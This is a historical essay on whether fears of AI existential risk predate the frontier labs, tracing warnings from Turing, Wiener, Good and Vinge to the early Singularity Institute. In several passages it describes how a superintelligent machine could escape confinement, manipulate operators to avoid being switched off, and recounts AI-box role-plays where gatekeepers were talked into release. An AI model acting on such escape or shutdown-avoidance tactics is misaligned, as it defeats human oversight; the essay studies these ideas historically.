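# The origins of concern about AI existential risk before the commercial AI labs

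## The capture charge and the historical reply

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Several people who warn of it run companies that build such systems, and critics say the warnings serve those companies. Richard Seymour, for example, argues in Jacobin (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026) that when insiders say their products could end the human race, they mean that their work "is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". The common reply is that the worry is much older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "corporate PR stunt" story is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades (testimony published by openparliament.ca).

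The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for the industry to slow down. President Donald Trump told a technology summit by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

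Sacks had made a related accusation a year earlier, in October 2025, when he charged Anthropic with a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats his words with approval. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In this report, *capture charge* means any accusation that talk of AI extinction serves AI companies by advertising their products or by shaping regulation in their favour.

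Critics differ on what AI companies supposedly gain from fears of extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts their accounts by motive. Some critics suspect hype, since an AI capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of office work. Others suspect distraction, because press coverage of extinction displaces coverage of plagiarism and water use. The most popular account is regulatory capture, in which the state decides that AI is so dangerous that it may trust only a few large, well-connected firms with it and shut out everyone else.

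### The terms

*Existential risk* is wider than extinction. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers threats of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and threats to permanently and drastically destroy that life's potential for desirable development. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would qualify even if people survived it, and so would some dystopias. Public statements are often narrower. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of other researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that mentions extinction but none of the other outcomes in Bostrom's definition. The statement, which Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reprints, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction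 from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. A program that can only play chess, however well, does not qualify. Definitions vary, partly for commercial reasons. Prospect cites Altman's definition, under which AGI covers any task where the machine can replace a "median" human, and objects that the term includes abilities that are feasible and commercially useful but leaves out others, such as empathy.

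*Superintelligence* means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. One proposed route to it is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that can do AI research design better systems, which design better ones in turn, and capability grows rapidly. This is a hypothesis, and a person can think AGI possible without accepting it. A little over a decade ago, the journalist Mark O'Connell spent some months among people who did accept it. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), he recalls Bostrom as their figurehead and describes the idea as "a runaway feedback loop".

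*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers, or humanity, intend. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which O'Connell retells, is a superintelligent system that a stationery company instructs to make as many paper clips as possible. The system converts all the matter it can reach, including people, into paper clips and paper-clip factories. It does this without malice, because its designers left human welfare out of its goal. O'Connell said at the time that he did not believe the argument, but he reports that its proponents meant the absurd example to illustrate a real problem.

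A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most to this history.

### Three claims inside one charge

Critics who agree that talk of extinction helps the companies can still disagree about where that talk came from and whether the speakers believe what they say. Evidence that refutes one version of the charge may not refute another, so the versions need separate names.

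The *invention claim* is that AI companies made up the extinction story. It is the strongest version of the charge and the easiest to test, because it depends on dates. A clear statement of the argument from before the companies existed, by someone with no AI product to sell, would refute it. The early text must contain the argument, not only the theme. Prospect traces the theme of threatening artificial beings back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made robots rebel and wipe out humans. A defender of the invention claim could accept this history and still maintain that companies were the first to present the plot as a forecast. Finding only fiction before the companies arrived, and serious predictions only afterwards, would support the claim.

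Published critics do not always go so far. The Prospect essay accuses the industry of exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and notes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the warning in 2014. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks executives more likely saw the narrative's power than secretly agreed on it.

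That is already the *instrument claim*, which holds that AI companies now use the story for their own ends, whoever began it. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) accuses executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic over AI" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks concedes more about the danger. Freedom Bunker quotes him from May 2025 describing loss of control and widespread job loss as "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought Anthropic was exaggerating them to advance an agenda.

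Internal documents that discuss the warnings as a sales or lobbying tool would be the best evidence for the instrument claim. Lobbying for rules that burden rivals more than the company would also support it, as would safety promises that lapse once they become expensive. Evidence against it would include real losses that a company accepted for safety, support for laws that bind the company, and warnings that its leaders gave when they had nothing to gain. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that sincerely feared its own models would speak up as they grew more capable, which is also when investors take the most interest.

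Anthropic's record has evidence for both sides. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state AI law, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei responded with a list of actions that included supporting the California AI law SB 53, delaying a model named Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. Amodei himself pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. He is right, and this limits what such sacrifices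 can prove, because outsiders can see them but have to guess at the reasoning behind them.

The *selection claim* is that sincere warnings attract money and attention when they suit the companies and fade when they don't, without anyone having to lie or even notice. The political writer David Karpf (2026) supplies its starting point in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He insists that the alarm coming out of the labs "isn't just marketing hype" and that the people raising it believe what they say, but adds that their belief gives nobody else a reason to share it. He also observes that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a social movement concerned with clear reasoning that has many followers in Silicon Valley.

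Testing the selection claim means following money and attention. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The center gives institutions grants that start at $50,000 and sometimes exceed half a million, and its fellows have worked at outlets such as the Guardian. Wilcox is writing as a partisan. The link he describes shows how selection could work, but showing that it does would require a comparison with how less convenient warnings fared. The linguist Emily Bender draws that kind of comparison in Prospect, where she complains that interviewers treat industry figures as the experts, whether they are cheerful or gloomy, and consign critics to a "sceptics box".

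On the other side, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. If people outside the companies worry as much as people inside, company money seems less necessary to explain the worry. This inference holds only if the researchers who answered resemble those who did not, and if what academics read and hear was not already selected to favour such worries.

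The selection claim also depends on which warnings count as convenient for the companies. Coxon attacked two frontier labs by name, and his posts drew more than 110 million views, according to Stoller. That looks like an unwelcome warning spreading very well. A critic can answer that the posts still suited the companies because they publicized how powerful the technology was. But if every warning counts as convenient, no evidence could count against the selection claim. Anyone who makes it has to say in advance which warnings the companies would rather not hear.

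When concern about AI existential risk began is directly relevant only to the claim that AI companies invented it. A company can still exploit a concern it did not invent, and donors can favour a school of thought that is older than their investments.

None of the three claims settles whether AI is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website, argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Sincerity also does not settle who should govern AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to an industry that polices itself.

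### Which date counts as "before"

The historical reply depends on what "before" means, because the commercial labs appeared at different times. Companies worked on AI long before today's frontier labs existed. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997. But the capture charge concerns companies that build general AI, and there are at least five defensible dates for when those companies first appeared.

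| Year | Event | Reason to draw the line here |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind | The oldest of today's frontier labs begins, with investors to persuade |
| 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | A large corporation now owns an AGI project |
| 2015 | Founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit | A second major lab appears, though without shareholders |
| 2019 | OpenAI's for-profit arm | OpenAI can offer investors a return |
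| 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | A general AI system becomes a mass-market product |

The choice of dividing line affects which warnings support the reply. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists warnings by Amodei in 2013, Elon Musk in 2014 and Altman in February 2015, ten months before Altman started OpenAI. All of these came after DeepMind was founded but before OpenAI was. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his involvement in work on AI's risks to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". That is true, since Anthropic was founded in 2021, but by 2016 Google had owned DeepMind for two years and OpenAI was already operating. If the dividing line were ChatGPT, even the labs' own early publications would count as coming before the commercial labs.

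The cut-off from here on is 2010, chosen because it is the strictest of the five dates for testing the historical reply. A warning from before 2010 is older than every one of today's frontier labs, so nobody can have written it to advertise one. A cut-off at the point when the labs had customers would be too lenient, because a start-up has reasons to impress investors long before it has anything to sell. The 2010 cut-off excludes much of the writing from 2010 to 2022, including some by people with no connection to any lab. For texts from that period, the author's employer and sources of money matter more than the date. An early date also doesn't rule out every motive to exaggerate, since a charity that lives on donations may gain by describing its chosen danger as a large one.

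The race counter-charge uses the same history against the people who worried about AI risk, with the argument that their concern itself helped create the labs and the competition between them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a present-day link of this kind. He writes that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads other companies to race too, even as its example pushes them toward better safety practices.

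## Warnings from mathematicians and computer scientists, 1951 to 2000

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science then at the University of Manchester, gave a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) questioned the common belief that people cannot make a machine think for them. Turing proposed teaching a machine much as a schoolmaster teaches a child, with one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. He thought machines that could learn this way would soon surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

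Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, included this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas that he posted as lukeprog (2012). It belongs there because Turing was making a forecast about real machines, even though he compared the outcome with Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave the subject only a few sentences, though, and explained how machines might overtake people but not why they would use their position to do harm.

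### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* published an adapted version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that scored possible moves by weighting several factors, then went back over past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After some hours of practice, it could beat its programmer.

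Wiener worried about the speed and literalness of such machines. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, and this fails if the machine finishes before they understand what they are seeing. An off switch is then little use, because they don't know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no information from his limbs about their position.

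A delay in stopping a machine is dangerous because the machine follows its instructions literally. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

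None of this requires a machine more intelligent than its owners, but Wiener expected the trouble to grow with intelligence. He explained why by analogy with slavery, arguing that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by specified rules. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

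Samuel's reply answers the fear that a machine will develop a will of its own and rebel, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner told it to. Wiener's problem arises in what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, since an instruction to maximize output may imply steps that the owner never considered and would have forbidden.

### Good's intelligence explosion

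The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. In December 1958, while working for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, he gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted that a good enough machine could design an even better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would no longer need to work. He wrote that the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". John von Neumann, another pioneer of computing, had come close to the idea in 1949. Lukeprog quotes him as saying that automata above a critical level of complexity could build ones more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive.

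By 1965 Good held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
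4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. One open question is whether anyone can build such a machine. Good considered it fairly probable that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he did not derive this figure.

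Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but this depends on how hard each further improvement is. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability doubles about every seven generations. If instead the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the machines improve forever but never get more than 22 per cent beyond their starting point. Good's premises are consistent with both cases, so his conclusion needs a further premise about how much each gain in intelligence helps produce the next, which he did not supply.

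The proviso in the last step is also odd, because Good assumed that the machine would have to tell people how to control it. Their safety would therefore depend on the cooperation of the thing they were trying to control. In his conclusions, he repeated that the machine would be the last invention but left out the proviso. Later authors often do the same, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

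I. J. Good's 1965 paper is a poor fit for a list of warnings because Good argued in it that people should build an ultraintelligent machine, and soon. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which another author had put at £100 billion or more. He conceded that the sign of this value was "uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. He also thought someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

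Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. In it, he recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. After Good's death, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy of the biography to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who quotes the passage.

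Barrat is the only source here for this reversal, and he had a reason to welcome it because he was writing a book about the dangers of AI. But he quotes the note at length, and Good is unlikely to have written a private note for publicity. Good's reason also had a precedent. In a 1966 book that lukeprog quotes, a writer named Cade predicted that nations would have to hand decisions to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by countries that had already done so.

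### The modern case in 1965

By the time Good's paper appeared, mathematicians had published many parts of today's case for AI existential risk, but they had not combined them.

| Part of the modern case | Position by 1965 |
|---|---|
| Machines could outstrip people and take control | Turing, 1951 |
| Machines that design machines could improve explosively | Good, 1959, and at more length in 1965 |
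| Human extinction is a possible result | Good, 1959 |
| A machine may pursue the stated purpose instead of the intended one | Wiener, 1960 |
| People may understand the problem too late to intervene | Wiener, 1960 |
| Machines with very different goals would all tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources | Missing |
| Great intelligence does not guarantee good values | No explicit argument |
| A method for giving a machine safe goals | Missing |

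The most serious gap in these warnings is the lack of a reason to expect harmful goals. Wiener showed that people can state a purpose badly, but the owner of his bottle factory loses only his money and can still shut the factory down once he notices. An argument for extinction has to explain why a machine would resist being stopped, or why it would take things that people need. Good raised the possibility of extinction but treated the machine's aim as something its builders would simply give it. Wiener's examples are a reason to doubt that this would be easy, though Good did not make the connection in either paper.

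In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reprints, Good considered the suggestion that people could always switch the machine off. He objected that the machine might recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. His argument explains how a clever machine could avoid being switched off, but not why it would try to. In a 1979 book by Pamela McCorduck, the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of matching such machines' goals to human ones, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The formal argument that machines with very different goals would all protect themselves and gather resources did not appear until 2008.

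### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge was a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He took the word *singularity* from von Neumann, who had used it for accelerating technical progress in general, but Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to it.

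Vinge's main addition to the argument about control was a thought experiment about confinement, in which the reader is locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the masters do about half a minute's worth of thinking in a year of the prisoner's time. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Vinge argued that over some years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Wiener had used the difference in speed to show that people might fail to notice a mistake, while Vinge used it to show that a machine could outmanoeuvre them, although he too assumed that the prisoner wanted to get out.

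Vinge defended these ideas in September 1998 on an email list for the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about radical technological change. The selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include some by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager strongly influenced by Vinge. Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. He thought the most likely outcome was a very rapid takeoff, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

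Robin Hanson, who had organised the discussion, complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. He objected more specifically that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress, and that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that computers might still be too weak to matter and that a threshold might lie ahead. Neither argument settles the question, but Hanson had identified Good's unstated premise that more capable machines would bring further progress fast enough for an intelligence explosion.

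### Those who welcomed the machines

Some people agreed with the forecast but were not alarmed by it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that people should build them anyway. In a passage Lukeprog quotes, he reasoned that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will sooner or later threaten any culture, and that only one that grows quickly enough has a chance of surviving them all. In a later book, which *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 1998, Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and called them "children of our minds".

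Moravec's dispute with the people who gave warnings was mostly about values. He saw robots as humanity's descendants, so he regarded their takeover as a succession. Bostrom later defined existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than human beings, so Moravec's future might not count as a catastrophe under that definition. Good had raised a difficulty for Moravec's view in 1970. He wrote that if machines cannot be conscious, a society made up only of machines would be a "zombie world", pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it.

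Moravec's forecast alarmed Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had also been reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected intelligent machines to bring something close to a utopia. Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or malicious act could spread out of control. From Moravec he borrowed the argument that a species seldom survives an encounter with a superior competitor. He proposed relinquishment, in which society would give up some lines of research altogether. He added little to the theory of why a machine would have harmful goals, since competition for resources can destroy the weaker side without malice.

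Most AI researchers neither welcomed the prospect nor warned against it. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom mentioned the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. He cited B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence because it is easier to make people in the usual way. The press took more interest. *Fortune* published a long feature by Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?* Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces the headline of a newspaper report on Wiener's views, "Machines That Think Held Evil". In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. *Timeline of AI safety* lists no organisation before the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000.

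### What the authors stood to gain

Some of these writers had links with industry, but none seems to have had an AI product that gained from the warning. Joy's company sold computers, and IBM sponsored and printed Good's first account of the intelligence explosion. Good also had ties to defence research. He held a post with the naval service, and in his 1965 paper he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

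The IBM lecture is the hardest case for this claim. After raising the possibility of extermination, Good argued that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to a critical size, so the change from poor machines to excellent ones would be abrupt. He therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers "especially important", because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Since IBM sold general-purpose computers, a suspicious reader could see this as an early safety argument that favours the sponsor's product. But Good also supported research on artificial neural networks, the main alternative, and IBM was not selling artificial intelligence. The passage is also only two paragraphs at the end of a technical lecture, so it would have been weak advertising.

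Good had a more ordinary interest in research money. In his 1965 paper, he discusses how much the world might spend on an ultraintelligent machine and predicts that close cooperation between people and computers will encourage "large grants". That interest gave him a reason to exaggerate what the machine could do, but less reason to mention that people might become redundant. Vinge did earn money from the idea as entertainment. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a malign superintelligence threatens a galaxy. Joy's proposal to abandon whole fields of research would have cost his own industry business if anyone had adopted it.

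Samuel had the closest connection to an actual AI program of anyone in this dispute, and he worked for IBM, which benefited from the program's fame. He used his position to deny that there was any danger, and in later comments on Wiener's work he regretted what he called, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". One employee's opinions do not establish IBM's policy, but they are the opposite of the claims of danger that critics now say AI companies use as a sales pitch.

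## The Singularity Institute's turn from building AGI to warning about it, 1996 to 2005

The Singularity Institute became the first organisation to work on AI risk, but its founders originally set out to build an AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at 17. He published a technical design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

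Yudkowsky was active on the Extropians email list, where Vinge had defended the idea of the singularity. In spring 1999 he launched a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about. In his launch notice, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he named the Extropians list as the new list's parent, invited members to pool their "time, brains, influence, and money", and welcomed requests for investment and business proposals. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked how two futurist organisations, the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, had found their early funders and become nonprofits, adding that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know.

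### A plan to start an AI industry

Yudkowsky published his plan on 1 January 2000. In the announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed to use open-source software to "spark the creation of an AI industry" and gave 2010 as the target date. The full document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), sets out a route that runs roughly as follows:

1. Volunteers write a free core for AI programs, as other volunteers had written the operating system Linux.
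2. Companies use it for a modest purpose, such as finding bugs and cutting the cost of writing software.
3. The savings create an industry, whose programmers and computers improve the shared core much faster than one team could.
4. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, pays for the final project. This is a *seed AI*, which starts out less intelligent than a human but can set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself.
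5. The seed AI runs on powerful hardware, probably rented supercomputers, until it surpasses human ability and can "decide what to do next".

Yudkowsky based his timetable on a fear of extinction, but he was worried about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war. He saw AI as the way to prevent this, so it had to come first. He chose 2010 as the probable deadline for building AI before nanotechnology arrived and said that 2005 would be better. The longest section listed in the announcement deals with what to do if nanotechnology arrives first, and none of the section headings concerns an AI with harmful goals.

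Yudkowsky also wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and supercomputer suppliers who would believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". He told supporters to prepare to oppose regulation of AI development, or to evade it if it passed. In the worst case, the open-source project might have to move to Australia or China.

In January 2000 Yudkowsky, the founder of the first AI risk nonprofit, argued that the danger of extinction was a reason to build AI as fast as possible. Critics of today's labs would recognise the reasoning that a catastrophe is coming, so responsible people must build AI first. But the labs warn about the technology they are building, while Yudkowsky was warning about a technology that other people were developing.

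### The institute's founding purpose

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia on 27 July 2000. Timelines Wiki, quoting a tax form, gives the institute's purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute's own history, on the page *About MIRI*, gives the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI".

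The word "Friendly" on the tax form shows that the AI's goals had become an issue by the time someone filled it in. But an organisation normally completes its return after the tax year ends, so the form is weak evidence of what the founders thought in July 2000.

Within weeks, Yudkowsky marked much of his January plan as obsolete. He had revised "Coding a Transhuman AI" and now thought a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected, so there might be no need to create an industry first. He was not acting out of caution. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

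The institute started modestly. In *Research Fellowship rules?* (August 2000), Yudkowsky asked a mailing list what paperwork he needed to become a fellow of his own institute. He said the arrangement would do until the institute was ready to start a coding project with several programmers, "which won't be for a while yet". In April 2001 the institute gained tax-exempt status as a charity, which Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He wrote that its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. He also mentioned that the institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

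### Goals as a design problem

Yudkowsky was confident early on because he believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the singularity, the result "would be too smart to be corrupted or lost", as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). One argument for this belief is that if there are facts about what is right, a mind much better than ours at discovering facts should discover these too, and act on them. Anyone who accepts this argument should want superintelligence as soon as possible, and has little need to tell it what to do.

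A machine could understand perfectly what people consider right and still pursue something else if its goals don't include doing what is right. According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

By June 2001 Yudkowsky had moved partway from building AGI to warning about it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of nearly 280 pages, treats an AI's goals as something its designers have to get right. It defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in any system advanced enough to make real-world plans. One of its main themes is that people wrongly expect machines to have human psychology. Yudkowsky called selfishness an evolved trait and thought it absurd to expect a machine to rebel as an oppressed human group might. This removes the science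 fiction reason for fearing AI, along with the assumption that a machine would have ordinary human decency.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to give an AI the aims behind correct actions rather than a list of the actions. As an example, he imagined a planet whose inhabitants fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would need that shared aim, and could then find out the facts and choose a side. He wrote that, at the extreme, a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong.

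He also argued that designers should not rely on keeping the AI stupid or feeding it false information, since such measures would fail in the long term, and that they should assume nobody could hold it by force. In March and July 2002 he tested a version of that last assumption by playing a confined AI that tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and both gatekeepers let him out. Two role-playing games with volunteers are not evidence of what trained staff would do with a real system, but they made Vinge's thought experiment about the prisoner more concrete.

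*Creating Friendly AI* tried to provide a method for giving a machine safe goals, which the earlier warnings lacked. It was also optimistic. Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. He replied that the story frightens people only because they can all tell that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement, they might not have to compromise on the design. It is far from certain that designers could build such an AI, and it would also need goals that made it act on that understanding.

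He also saw no reason to stop. The policy chapter puts a minus sign beside regulation and beside relinquishment, which Joy had proposed, and a plus sign beside selective support for projects. A month after the document appeared, the institute formally began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help create an AI.

### The realisation of late 2002

According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, in late 2002 Yudkowsky reexamined the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him. He had no code ready to run, and he doubted whether the designs were coherent enough to have definite consequences. But he was shaken that he had intended to carry them out and had argued carefully for doing so.

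*Creating Friendly AI* already describes humanity's future as at stake, so Yudkowsky knew of the danger. His 2008 essay explains why he had carried on regardless. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had acknowledged that he might fail, but had not believed, in any way that affected his plans, that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

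Yudkowsky had once argued that a project which delays for the sake of safety will lose to others that don't care about safety at all. He now realised that he "was not being graded on a curve", meaning that a project could be safer than its rivals and still be far too dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful team has a 10 per cent chance of building a safe superintelligence and its careless rivals have a 1 per cent chance. The careful team seems to have a duty to hurry because it is ten times more likely to succeed, but it would still kill everyone nine times out of ten.

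He also put the burden of proof on the builders. Other would-be builders told him that he could not be certain their designs would fail. He answered that very few possible designs lead to a good outcome, so someone who does not know how to find one will almost certainly fail, and not knowing the odds does not make success more likely. The only rule that could have saved his younger self was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

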